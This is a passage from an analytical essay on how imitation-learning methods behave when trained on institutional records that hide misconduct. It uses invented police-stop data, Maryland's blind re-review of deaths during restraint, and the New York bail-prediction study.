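At temperature *τ* = 1 the clone's action probabilities are unchanged, and as *τ* approaches 0 the clone always picks the most common action. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a perfect clone at *τ* = 1 can't outperform its best demonstrator, because its average reward is the mean of the demonstrators' average rewards. At a low temperature the clone acts like a majority vote, so it outperforms the best demonstrator whenever the majority's choices earn a higher average reward than that demonstrator's.

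To test whether a model can outperform the chess players it imitates, researchers trained three models on online games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively, without giving the models the rules or the ratings. At a temperature near zero, the first two models played at a level of about 1,500, better than any player in their training data. The third did not outperform its players.

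Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players blunder in different ways, so a vote removes the blunders, while players rated near 1,500 make more similar moves. The variety of moves in their datasets fell as the rating limit rose, which fits this explanation. However, they could measure variety only in positions that came up often, and this excludes most of the middle of the game.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of facts and simulated 100 experts, each of whom had the right answer for only 20% of them. The experts' errors were independent, so their wrong answers rarely agreed. A small language model trained on their statements, about 80% of which were false, answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer.

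Abreu and colleagues also point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, and a majority vote then gives the wrong answer. The invented stops contain both situations:

| Temperature | Groundless stops in A | Groundless stops in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 338 | 1 | 339 |
| 0.25 | 387 | 0 | 387 |
| Near 0 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

In B, groundless stops are exceptions, like chess blunders, so the vote removes all 20. In A, officers stop people without grounds 70% of the time, so the vote makes the model do it every time. A developer who tested the model only in B would think the method worked perfectly.

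Hiding the district from the model would change the result. Across both districts, officers stopped 300 of the 800 people who gave no grounds for a stop, so a majority vote would let all such people go. This works only because officers let most of them go overall. If officers in A had met 1,200 such people and stopped 70% of them, the combined rate would have been 54%, and the majority vote would have been to stop all such people in B as well. The model might also infer the district from other details.

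Shared misconceptions matter less if people who know a subject write about it more than people who don't. For two demonstrators, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that a model can outperform both in this way only if the following average over cases is positive:

average of [R_a(x) − R_b(x)] × [g(a | x) − g(b | x)] > 0

*R_a*(*x*) measures how well *a* handles case *x*, and *g*(*a* | *x*) is the probability that a recorded example of that case comes from *a*. A lawyer who answers most of the legal questions in a dataset makes the average positive. Stop forms tend to do the opposite, because an officer who lets someone go files no form. Officers who handle encounters without grounds for a stop badly therefore write nearly all the records of those encounters.

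### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Instead of counting every demonstrator equally, a method can try to work out who is good. ILEED, introduced in 2022, estimates a policy and each demonstrator's expertise at the same time. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, explain that it treats poor decisions as random choices among the available actions. For a single kind of case with two possible actions, a simplified version is:

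Pᵢ(a | x) = αᵢ π(a | x) + (1 − αᵢ)/2

Here π is the good policy and *αᵢ* is the expertise of officer *i*, which ranges from 0 (decides by coin toss) to 1 (always follows π). The method searches for the policy and expertise values that make the recorded actions most likely.

Suppose ten officers in district A each meet 40 of the 400 people who give no grounds for a stop. Seven officers stop everyone, and three stop nobody. If the good policy is to stop people, the seven have an expertise of 1, and the method must treat the other three officers' 120 decisions as coin tosses. The log-likelihood is then 120 × ln(1/2), or about −83. If the good policy is to let people go, the method must treat 280 decisions as coin tosses, and the log-likelihood is about −194.

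The method therefore treats stopping people as the mark of a good officer, and rates the three who refrain at 0, the worst possible score. It recommends stopping all 400. If every officer had stopped 70% of the people they met, all ten would have received the same rating, and the method would have had no differences to learn from.

LEOS-IL, a method by Pan and colleagues, treats each demonstrator's record as a mixture of actions from one good policy and one bad policy, and does not assume that errors are random. A demonstrator's expertise is the share of their actions that comes from the good policy. The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator took each action. If the demonstrators differ in quality, these predictions contain information about which actions belong together. The method uses them to score every action, re-estimates each demonstrator's expertise from the scores,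 and repeats. If the expertise estimates are nearly equal, it restarts from different initial values.

The scores can come out backwards, because swapping the labels "good" and "bad" explains the data equally well. An expert therefore judges a few actions, and LEOS-IL reverses all the scores if most of those actions were scored wrongly. Pan and colleagues asked the expert five questions, though a single question worked about as well. LEOS-IL then uses the scores as a reward to train a policy by trial and error in a simulator, and refines the scores during training.

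LEOS-IL was tested on simulated walking, running and swimming robots. Each of six demonstrators supplied 5,000 actions, some from a fully trained controller and the rest from an early, poorly trained one. In the harder test, only 5–15% of each demonstrator's actions came from the fully trained controller. The table shows the average reward each method earned in this test. The last column shows the result for a standard imitation method that received only the fully trained controller's actions.

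| Robot | Plain cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL | Good actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 1,377 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,754 | 3,768 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 28 | 34 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 437 | 605 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

About nine in ten actions were bad, and the bad ones came from a consistent policy, so a majority vote would have failed. LEOS-IL shows that a model can find good decisions even when they are in the minority.

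Pan and colleagues helped the method by setting the share of actions it treated as good to the true share, 10%. When they set it to 20% for the Ant robot, the reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757. An institution that overstated how many of its decisions were sound could do similar damage. A police department also can't let a model learn by making thousands of experimental stops.

Applied to the ten officers in district A, the method could separate the habit of stopping people from the habit of letting them go, but it would still need someone to say which habit was good. A developer who asked a supervisor or looked up the official finding would get the answer that the stops were justified, and the method would again rate the three careful officers worst. A few correct answers from someone outside the department could prevent this, provided the data showed which people had given officers real grounds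 to stop them.

### Correcting people towards what they meant

ILEED and LEOS-IL can change how much each recorded action counts. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, also let the model learn actions that nobody took. They assume that all the demonstrators are trying to show the same policy, and that each recorded action is close to the intended one. The model can therefore choose any action *a′* within a distance Δ of the recorded action *a*. Training minimizes:

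L(θ) = −Σ₍ₓ,ₐ₎ Σₐ′ R(x, a′) ln π_θ(a′ | x)

The inner sum covers the nearby actions, and *R* is the model's probability for each of them, rescaled to add up to 1. The loss is low when the model confidently picks one nearby action, whether or not it is the recorded one. Because neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar situations, the model usually learns a smoother rule than the data show.

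In one test, a simulated person tried to demonstrate a simple V-shaped curve but made random errors. Plain cloning learned a more complicated curve that followed the errors. As Δ increased, the learned curve became simpler but could drift away from the demonstrations. Sagheb and Losey recommend setting Δ between 0.2 and 0.5 for actions rescaled to a standard size. They also tested the method on driving, pole balancing and robot-arm control, including air hockey, and report that it generally outperformed the alternatives.

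The method suits actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle, but a stop is a yes-or-no decision. If we code stopping someone as 1 and letting them go as 0, any Δ below 1 allows only the recorded action, so the method becomes plain cloning. Once Δ reaches 1, both actions are always in range. Any consistent rule then fits perfectly, including stopping everyone or nobody, so the records no longer affect what the model learns.

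Drug doses are a more natural application. Suppose doctors give most patients 10 mg of a painkiller but give 9 mg to one group with the same pain. With a range of 1 mg, a dose of 9.5 mg for everyone would fit every record. The model could therefore remove the difference, but it might not, because separate doses of 9 and 10 mg would fit equally well. If the group had received 6 mg, no single dose would fit both groups. Sagheb and Losey did not design their method to correct bias, but this reasoning suggests it could sometimes remove a small one.

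### Learning a bias to recognise a goal

Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, tested imitation directly on systematically biased behaviour. The task was to guess a journey's destination from its start. In their example, someone always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north, although a route that starts east is just as short. If this person sets off east, they are probably going somewhere else. A method that expects people to choose equally among the shortest routes would miss this.

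GRAIL trains a separate imitation policy for each possible goal. It then compares a new journey with all the policies and picks the goal whose policy predicts the observed moves best. For *T* observed moves, the score for goal *g* is:

S_g = −(1/T) Σₜ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

Here π_g(*sₜ*) is the move that the policy for goal *g* predicts in situation *sₜ*, and *aₜ* is the actual move. Elhadad and colleagues used a small grid with two destinations and generated ten journeys to each, always by the same preferred route. Given the first 20–40% of a journey, all three versions of GRAIL identified every goal correctly, for an F₁ score of 1. A method that learned the routes by reinforcement learning scored 0.3–0.5.

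GRAIL also did better when the simulated traveller wasted time by turning around before each move. With six possible goals and 10% of the journey visible, its three versions scored 0.42–0.47, compared with 0.31 for the other method.

Imitation is useful in these tests because it preserves the demonstrator's bias. That bias was harmless, since the preferred route was as short as the alternatives. The researchers also labelled every training journey with its true destination. A stop form has no equivalent label for the officer's true motive. If a developer sorted stops by the suspected crime, a stop that an officer made to meet a quota could carry the label "weapon possession". GRAIL would then learn quota-driven stops as part of how officers look for weapons. It could help an auditor recognise quota-driven stops, but only after someone had found enough clear examples of each motive.

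### Approvals, confidence scores and known failures

A developer can also ask people which decisions were good. The simplest way to use their answers is to drop the decisions that the institution rejected. In the invented example, supervisors approved all 500 stops, so this filter removes nothing and the clone still makes 300 groundless stops.

A stricter filter that kept only approved decisions would do worse. People whom officers let go have no official finding, so this filter would also remove all 500 cases in which nobody was stopped. Every remaining example would be a stop, and the clone would stop everyone, including the 800 people who gave no grounds for a stop.

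Some methods use a confidence score instead of a yes-or-no filter. Pan and colleagues describe one from 2019, called IC-GAIL, that gives demonstrations more or less weight according to such scores. For a simple clone, if *cᵢ* is the probability that decision *i* was good, training would maximize:

L(θ) = Σᵢ cᵢ ln π_θ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

If the scores come from the official findings, every stop has a score of 1 and the result does not change. More accurate scores help, but possibly less than expected. Suppose an outside reviewer catches half the groundless stops in district A and gives them a score of 0. That leaves 140 groundless stops and 120 cases in which officers let someone go. The clone would still stop 54% of the people it has no grounds to stop, or about 215 of the 400.

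Majority copying would still stop all 400, because stops remain more common. But if the reviewer caught 60% of the groundless stops, only 112 would remain, and majority copying would let everyone go. The clone would still stop about 193 people. Majority copying can produce a perfect result from an imperfect review, as long as the review catches more than 160 of the 280 groundless stops (57%).

New York's supervisors fall far short of that. In late 2025, they rejected too few stops to have caught even a quarter of those the monitor judged unlawful. An independent review could supply better labels.

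Other methods learn from labelled failures as well as successes. A failed demonstration can rule out rewards that would make the failure look sensible. The invented records contain 300 failures, but none are labelled as failures.

### Doing better on named costs

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, avoid judging individual decisions. They start from the theory that people facing a difficult task often settle for an acceptable result instead of looking for the best one. A beginner may be content to land a simulated spacecraft without crashing, even if the landing is slow and jerky. The developer lists measurable costs, such as distance from the landing pad and unwanted rotation, and the model tries to beat the demonstrations on all of them. Its penalty for a new attempt *ξ*, compared with a demonstration *ξ̃*, is:

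penalty = Σₖ max(0, αₖ [fₖ(ξ) − fₖ(ξ̃)] + 1)

Here *fₖ* is the *k*th cost and *αₖ* sets how much the model must improve on it. When the penalty reaches zero, the new attempt is better on every listed cost, so it would be acceptable to anyone who accepted the demonstration and cared only about those costs. Shah and colleagues report that their method met this standard much more often than existing methods.

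The approach looks promising for policing because a developer could list groundless stops as a cost, but this requires a true count of them. With *α* = 0.01 and 280 groundless stops in district A, the penalty would be zero for a policy that made 180 or fewer. But the forms list a ground for every stop, so the count taken from them is zero. Using that count, a policy that made no groundless stops would have a penalty of 1, and so would a policy that made 400 and ticked "furtive movement" each time.

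### Learning from rankings

It is often easier to say which of two demonstrations is better than to score either one. T-REX, a method from 2019, learns a reward from such rankings. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give its formula for the probability that someone prefers demonstration *j* to demonstration *i*:

P(j preferred to i) = exp(r(j)) / [exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))]

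Here *r*(*j*) is the total reward of demonstration *j*. The method finds rewards that make the known rankings likely. Because it learns what makes one demonstration rank above another, it can sometimes recommend behaviour better than any in the data. If the rankings are bad, it can also recommend behaviour worse than any in the data. For example, if supervisors under pressure for numbers ranked the seven officers who stop everyone above the three who refrain, T-REX would assign high rewards to groundless stops. Complaints might give a better ranking, since in Chicago they helped to predict misconduct even when investigators had not sustained them.

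D-REX, from 2020, generates rankings automatically. It clones the demonstrators, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. In district A, the clone stops 70% of people without grounds. Replacing half of its decisions with coin tosses reduces this to 60%, and replacing all of them reduces it to 50%. D-REX would rank the 70% version highest and infer that groundless stops are good.

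In district B, noise raises the rate of groundless stops from 5% towards 50%, so D-REX would infer that such stops are bad there. A system optimising the resulting reward would stop all 400 people in A and none in B, just as majority copying does. The assumption that noise makes behaviour worse fails in A because the officers there already did worse than random choice would.

Correct rankings can also cause these methods to fail. Kim and colleagues prove this with an example that has three possible actions. A good demonstrator always takes the best action, two mediocre demonstrators almost always take the second action, and a bad one always takes the third. The rankings correctly place the good demonstrator and both mediocre ones above the bad one. But the second action appears in more of the higher-ranked demonstrations, so T-REX assigns it all the reward and assigns the best action none.

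The example depends on leaving out any comparison between the good demonstrator and the mediocre ones. If the mediocre demonstrators take the best action 1% of the time, adding those two comparisons makes T-REX give all the reward to the best action. The proof shows that correct rankings can be insufficient, and that a developer needs to know which comparisons are missing. A department that ranked only its worst officers below everyone else would leave out the most useful comparisons, those between its good and mediocre officers.

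### Stating how wrong each demonstrator could be

Kim and colleagues propose a different kind of outside information. For each demonstrator, someone declares an upper limit on how far the reward from that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits, instead of looking for the single one that best predicts the recorded actions.

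Let *d* list how often a demonstrator takes each action in each situation, and let *r* list the corresponding rewards. The demonstrator's shortfall is:

shortfall(r, d) = max over d′ of (r · d′) − r · d

Here *d′* covers everything that someone could have done. If *εₖ* is the declared limit for demonstrator *k*, the method keeps the rewards for which:

shortfall(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every k

The rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, so that the limits have a fixed scale. Each new demonstrator can only remove rewards from the set. If one demonstrator behaves almost perfectly and has a low limit, the remaining rewards can't be far wrong. Kim and colleagues also prove that the method can work when no demonstrator is close to perfect, provided that the demonstrators together rule out every seriously wrong reward and the declared limits are close to the true shortfalls.

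They compare this with likelihood-based methods, such as ordinary IRL with noisy rationality. In a version of their proof adapted to stops, one careful officer has a declared limit of 0.01 and lets 99% of people go when there are no grounds to stop them. The other officers always stop such people and have a limit of 1, the maximum. The careful officer's limit rules out any reward that favours stopping these people by more than about 0.01, however many other officers there are.

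A likelihood-based method counts the other officers' actions as evidence of what is good. If *β* = 1 for everyone, three such officers are enough for the method to assign a reward of 1 to stopping people and 0 to letting them go. Kim and colleagues prove that the error can remain this large even when the feasible-set method's error is arbitrarily small. The proof requires the likelihood-based method to treat the bad officers as at least slightly reliable, because it would ignore them if their *β* were 0.

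The experiments support the theory. In a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the others. When all 20 demonstrators were included, 19 ignored any given portal, so the most common behaviour there was wrong. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the feasible-set method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the likelihood-based method's error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

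In another test, five simulated demonstrators each used one of five arithmetic tools correctly and the other four incorrectly. A small language model trained with the feasible-set method on all five demonstrators preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Averaged over training sets with one to five demonstrators, the rate was 70%, compared with 32% for the likelihood-based method, which was worse than chance.

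These are among the best results any method has achieved against errors that most demonstrators share. However, the demonstrators made mistakes because they lacked knowledge, and the researchers had no reason to understate those mistakes, while an institution might have one.

### When the institution sets the limit

For the 400 people in district A whom officers had no grounds to stop, the true reward is 1 for letting a person go and 0 for stopping them. Officers stop 70% of them, so their true shortfall is 0.7. If the department declares a shortfall limit of 0.02, perhaps because its supervisors rejected only 2% of stops, the method excludes the true reward. The remaining rewards treat the two actions as almost equal, favouring letting people go by at most 0.03 or stopping them by at most 0.07.

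The method still has to choose one of these rewards. Kim and colleagues pick the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline that is supposed to be much worse. They suggest random behaviour as the baseline when no natural one is available. Officers stop 70% of these people and random behaviour would stop 50%, so the rule picks the reward that most favours stopping people, and a system that pursued this reward would stop all 400.

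An accurate limit of 0.7 would allow the true reward again, along with every other reward. With the random baseline, the rule would still choose to reward stops, because it assumes that officers do better than chance. If the developer used "stop everyone" as the baseline instead, the rule would choose the true reward. The developer could also declare a limit of 0 for the three careful officers and 1 for the other seven, which would rule out every reward that favours stopping. Both solutions require the developer to already know what the department's records hide.

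Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown. They suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the model's performance on separate data. If those data are also the department's approved decisions, they will contain the same errors.

The table below summarizes how these methods would fare with records of rationalized misconduct. Where possible, the results come from the invented stops.

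| Method | What it needs | Does an institutional record supply it? | Result under rationalized misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority copying | Errors that differ from person to person | Not when many officers share a habit | Groundless stops fall from 20 to 0 in B but rise from 280 to 400 in A |
| ILEED | Poor decisions that look random | Not when the misconduct is consistent | Rates the careful officers in A worst and stops all 400 people |
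| LEOS-IL | Demonstrators of differing quality and a few correct answers from an expert | It may identify the officers, but its findings give wrong answers | Separates the two habits but labels the wrong one as good |
| Counterfactual Behavior Cloning | Actions close to the intended ones | Sometimes for doses, but not for yes-or-no decisions | Copies the officers, or stops depending on the records at all |
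| GRAIL | Examples labelled with their true goal | Only the stated goal | Learns the misconduct as part of the stated goal |
| Filtering, confidence scores or labelled failures | Accurate judgments of individual decisions | It has judgments, but they approve every stop | All 300 groundless stops remain |
| Focused satisficing | A true measure of each cost | Only the costs that officers recorded | Finds no groundless stops to reduce |
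| T-REX | Correct rankings with the important comparisons included | Possibly, but supervisors may rank activity above lawfulness | Can learn to value groundless stops |
| D-REX | Demonstrators who do better than random behaviour | Not in A | 400 groundless stops in A and none in B |
| Feasible reward sets | A true limit on each demonstrator's shortfall | Probably a limit that is too low | Excludes the true reward and, with a random baseline, stops all 400 people in A |

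## Maryland's blind re-review of deaths during restraint

Several of the methods above could have worked if someone outside the institution had judged individual decisions accurately. Maryland commissioned such judgments on deaths that its Office of the Chief Medical Examiner had already investigated. The office's medical examiners state a cause for each death, such as a gunshot wound, and a manner: natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. When someone dies after police restrain them, the official manner of death affects whether anyone looks further into what the officers did.

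David Fowler, who led the office until 2019, testified in 2021 for Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who had knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes. Fowler said the manner of Floyd's death was undetermined, but the jury convicted Chauvin of murder. More than 450 medical experts then asked Maryland to review the deaths in custody that Fowler's office had handled. The state appointed a team of forensic and social scientists to design an audit, and the Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2025) published the results in May 2025.

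### Choosing and blinding the cases

The designers started with 1,313 deaths in custody from 2003 to 2019. They searched the office's summaries for terms such as "prone", "handcuff" and "cocaine intoxication", looked for more cases in public databases, and read 139 complete files. They kept 87 cases in which someone had collapsed or died unexpectedly during or soon after restraint. Police had restrained 68 of these people, and security guards, relatives or others had restrained the other 19.

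Twelve forensic pathologists, seven of them working in the US, reviewed the files, three to a case. Staff had removed the office's conclusions and anything that might reveal the dead person's race, including hair and eye colour, but had kept the factual observations. After giving an opinion, the reviewers saw the autopsy photographs, which showed skin colour, and could revise it. They changed their opinion on the manner of death in only 9 of 255 reviews. They knew whether police were involved, because the designers could not hide details such as handcuffs without hiding medically relevant facts.

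The three reviewers agreed independently on 38 cases. They met online to discuss the other 49 and reached a consensus on 36 of them.

| Office's ruling | Cases | Reviewers: homicide | Accident | Natural | Undetermined | No consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Undetermined | 59 | 29 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 11 |
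| Total | 87 | 48 | 11 | 1 | 14 | 13 |

The reviewers' consensus differed from the office's ruling in 44 cases. In 36 of these, all three reviewers called the death a homicide and the office had not. They had reached that opinion independently in 21 of the 36. They also agreed with every homicide ruling the office had made, so the only errors they found on homicide were deaths the office had failed to rule homicides.

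One of the 36 was Anton Black, a teenager who died in 2018. Video showed police holding him down for more than six minutes (Witte and Skene, 2025, *Dozens of deaths in police custody were misclassified in autopsies*). Fowler attributed the death to a sudden cardiac event during the struggle, and the office ruled it an accident.

In its press release, *Audit Identifies Significant Misclassifications of Deaths, Calls for Review of Cases*, the Attorney General's office explains that "homicide" here means another person's actions contributed to the death, and that the ruling does not establish misconduct or a crime. Under professional guidelines from 2002, medical examiners should ask whether the person would have died without the other person's deliberate act, even if nobody meant to kill. A death during a lawful restraint can therefore be ruled a homicide, and a developer who used these rulings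 as labels for misconduct would mislabel some officers' decisions.

### Excited delirium

In 42 of the 87 cases, the office's stated cause of death mentioned "excited delirium", "agitated delirium" or a similar term. "Excited delirium" describes a state of extreme and possibly fatal agitation, often with aggression, great strength and little sensitivity to pain. The Florida medical examiner Charles Wetli and a co-author introduced the term in 1985, in a paper on seven people who had died after police restrained them.

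Medical examiners came to use the diagnosis widely. Fowler and his colleague Pamela Southall endorsed it in two papers in the late 2000s. One described 45 deaths in police custody in Maryland. The office had attributed 24 of them to excited or agitated delirium and classified only six as homicides.

The diagnosis never gained acceptance in medicine more broadly, and it has no agreed definition or diagnostic standard. A 2020 review of published cases found that more severe restraint was associated with a higher risk of death, and concluded that examiners had been using the term for deaths related to restraint. The American Psychiatric Association rejected the diagnosis that year, and the American Medical Association followed in 2021. The National Association of Medical Examiners did not withdraw its support until 2023.

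The office had ruled 39 of the 42 delirium deaths undetermined and one a homicide, whereas the reviewers called 25 of them homicides. Part of the disagreement may reflect later knowledge, because the reviewers worked in 2024 and some important research on the dangers of face-down restraint appeared after 2019. However, the "but for" guideline was already available in 2002. In many cases the office acknowledged in its report that restraint had contributed to the death, yet did not call it a homicide.

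### Fowler's reasoning and the criminal reviews

Fowler favoured "undetermined" when he believed there was too little information for a firm conclusion, according to *Forensic failures*, a Baltimore Banner article that the police union FOP Lodge 4 reposted. He did not immediately respond when The Baltimore Banner and the Associated Press asked for comment on the audit.

The files partly support this reasoning. In 75 of the 87 cases, at least one reviewer found too little information about how long the restraint had lasted, and the reviewers themselves left 14 deaths undetermined. They mainly objected that the office also chose "undetermined" when it knew restraint had contributed to a death but could not say how much, even though the size of the contribution does not matter under the guideline.

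Maryland's governor ordered the Attorney General to review the 36 deaths that all three reviewers had called homicides and five more that two of the three had. The purpose of these reviews is to decide whether the evidence justifies reopening a criminal investigation. Mary Croker died in 2010 after officers placed her on her stomach, and all three reviewers called her death a homicide. In *Office of the Attorney General Concludes OCME Audit Case Review* (2026), prosecutors said they had too little evidence to prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

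By late November 2026 they had declined to reopen at least five other cases, including those of Thomas Rawls (WCBM, *Maryland OAG finds no basis to reopen investigation into 2006 death*, 2026) and Yekuna McDonald (Guzik, *Maryland AG says no sufficient evidence to reopen 2012 death case*).

These decisions do not contradict the reviewers' findings, because proving a crime requires much more than showing that restraint contributed to a death. A lack of charges at the time also does not independently confirm the office's original ruling, since prosecutors use such rulings when deciding what to pursue. Witte and Skene cite a national investigation of 443 deaths that medical examiners or coroners had ruled accidental, only two of which led to criminal charges.

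In a September 2026 notice about another of the cases, the Maryland Office of the Attorney General said the medical examiner's office had not changed the cause or manner of death in any of the 41. A developer who trained a model on the official death certificates would therefore still be using the rulings the reviewers rejected.

### Errors that depend on the case

Label noise is the difference between the labels in a dataset and the correct ones. A common way to correct for it assumes that each category has a fixed error rate. Treat the reviewers' consensus as correct for the moment, and let *s* be the chance that the office recorded a homicide as one. The office did so in 12 of 48 cases, so *s* = 0.25. Since it never called a death a homicide when the reviewers disagreed, the correction is simple:

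estimated homicides = recorded homicides / s

For all 87 cases, this gives 12 / 0.25 = 48, which is right by construction. The table shows the same correction applied to each group.

| Group | Cases | Office's homicides | Estimate with s = 0.25 | Reviewers' homicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24 | 7 | 28 | 16 |
| Black or Hispanic | 63 | 5 | 20 | 32 |
| Restraint by police | 68 | 5 | 20 | 35 |
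| Restraint by others | 19 | 7 | 28 | 13 |

The correction estimates 28 homicides among 24 white people, which is impossible, and far too few among everyone else. It fails because the office's error rate varied with the dead person's race and with who applied the restraint. Of the deaths that the reviewers called homicides, the office missed 84% when the person was Black and 56% when the person was white. It missed 86% when police had applied the restraint and 46% when someone else had.

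A model trained with this correction would have the same problem. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's estimate of the chance that case *x* was really a homicide. Training fits *s* × *f*(*x*) to the office's rulings. If the only input were whether the person was white, the best-fitting *f*(*x*) would be 100% for white people and 32% for everyone else, a gap of 68 percentage points. The reviewers called 67% of the deaths of white people and 51% of the other deaths homicides, a gap of 16 points. The office's uncorrected rates, 29% and 8%, were both far too low, but their gap of 21 points was much closer to the reviewers'.

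The remedy is to let the error rate depend on the case, by replacing *s* with *s*(*x*):

P(office records homicide | x) = s(x) × f(x)

The office's records give only the product of two rates, the share of deaths that were homicides and the share of those homicides that the office identified. If it called 8% of a group's deaths homicides, perhaps 8% were homicides and it identified them all, or perhaps half were and it identified 16% of them. Separating the two rates requires an assumption or a second opinion like the one the reviewers supplied.

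The audit does not establish why the errors differed. The reviewers didn't know the person's race when they first gave an opinion, so knowledge of race cannot explain those opinions. But police had restrained a larger share of the Black and Hispanic people than of the white people, and the audit does not separate the influence of race from that of police restraint among the missed homicides. Reviewer bias against police could also explain the difference by who applied the restraint. A general readiness to blame police is less likely because the reviewers called a smaller share of deaths homicides when police had applied the restraint (51%, compared with 68%), though the cases may have differed in other ways.

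### Beyond the 87 cases

Even for similar cases, the estimates are rough. The office recognised 5 of the 32 homicides of Black people, or 16%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 32%. If it recorded ten homicides in a new group of similar deaths, dividing by that rate would give an estimate of about 64 actual homicides, with a range of about 31 to 145. There are far too few cases to estimate a separate rate for every combination of race, type of restraint and county.

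The 87 audited cases were also not a random sample of the 1,313 deaths in custody, because the designers had deliberately left out deaths that plainly had nothing to do with restraint. The office missed homicides in 41% of the audited cases, but that figure can't be applied to all 1,313 deaths. The audit may also have overlooked some restraint deaths, since the search depended partly on the office's own wording. In 40 of the 87 cases, the stated cause of death did not mention restraint, asphyxia or police arrest, and other files may have contained none of the search terms.

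A random sample of the rest would fill this gap. Suppose reviewers checked 100 of the roughly 1,226 other deaths and found five missed homicides. Each reviewed death would represent about 12.3 deaths, so the estimated total would be 36 + 5 × 12.3, or about 97. The 95% interval would be wide, from about 63 to 173.

Reviewers who give a second opinion on the same file can also repeat its factual errors. Only two of the 87 files included video, two had no autopsy photographs, and many others had too few. Reviewers sometimes noticed injuries in the photographs that the autopsy report had omitted, but they often had only the police account of the restraint. The Appeal reports that Southall, who performed the autopsy of Tyrone West in 2013, admitted in a deposition that detectives had attended it and informed her narrative. Removing her conclusion from the file would still leave reviewers with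 a factual account that the detectives had influenced.

### Re-reviews as training data

The audit did not test the uses proposed below. An institution could have outside experts review a random sample of its decisions, plus extra cases that contain suspicious phrases. In Maryland, the 42 delirium files contained 24 of the 36 missed homicides, whereas 42 files picked at random from the 87 would have contained about 17. The developer would need to record each case's chance of selection to keep the extra cases from inflating the estimated error rate. The reviewers' opinions could then replace the official findings in the sample, and a separate model could learn which other records are most likely to be wrong. Some reviewed cases should stay out of training to test the result.

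For police stops, reviewers could watch the footage and give an opinion before reading the officer's stated reason, much as Maryland's reviewers gave an opinion before seeing photographs. They would eventually need to read the reason, because whether a stop is legal depends on what the officer knew. Counting how often they then changed their opinions would show how much the stated reason influenced them.

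Expert opinions would still be noisy labels. One of Maryland's reviewers called 31% of their cases homicides and another called 82%, even though the cases were randomly assigned. When two of three reviewers say homicide, a developer could keep all three opinions and train the model to give homicide a probability of two-thirds. Opinions from before the reviewers' meetings are better for this, because opinions given after discussing a case are no longer independent. Averaging can't remove a mistaken belief that all the reviewers share. A blind panel in 2005 might have accepted excited delirium as readily as the office did.

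The work is slow and expensive. The audit required 261 expert reviews, and each file went through three rounds of checks to remove identifying details. At the planned pace of 24 reviews a week, reviewing all 1,313 deaths three times each would take more than three years. Bringing in a third reviewer only when the first two disagreed would have avoided at least 38 of the 261 reviews, or 15%.

Delay also makes these reviews harder. In its *First Annual Report on OCME Audit Case Reviews* (2025), the Attorney General's office said that it had no dedicated funding for the criminal reviews and that some jurisdictions had trouble finding complete files for older cases. An institution that reviewed a small sample every year could ask for missing footage and question witnesses while both were still available.

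## Bail and knee-pain studies that learn from outcomes instead of decisions

Many records already include what happened after a decision, which is a cheaper check on it than expert reviews like Maryland's. A developer can train a model to predict that outcome instead of the professional's decision, as Goel and colleagues did when they used New York's stop forms to predict whether officers would find a weapon. The stated reason can still be an input, but it gets weight in the model only if it helps predict the outcome.

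### Judges and missed court dates

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges are supposed to base this decision on whether the defendant would return to court if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; final journal version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested how well judges predict this.

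Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on the released defendants, using their age, current charge and criminal record but not their race. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who did not, the model ranked the first as riskier 71% of the time.

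Judges released almost half of the defendants in the top 1% of the model's predicted risk, and 56% of those released missed a court date. The judges may have known the risk and still thought jail too harsh. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, so the lenient and strict judges had similar defendants.

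The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter group had chosen the extra people they jailed by the model's predicted risk, all of them would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third did, and the rest came from across the range of predicted risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that releasing people in order of predicted risk would have cut missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or let the city jail 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. The share of Black and Hispanic people in jail would have stayed about the same, and a version of the model that lowered this share still reduced missed court dates. A similar analysis of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large US counties counted both missed court dates and new arrests, and found smaller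 reductions of 18.8% in these outcomes or 24.5% in the number of people jailed.

### A model of the judges' choices

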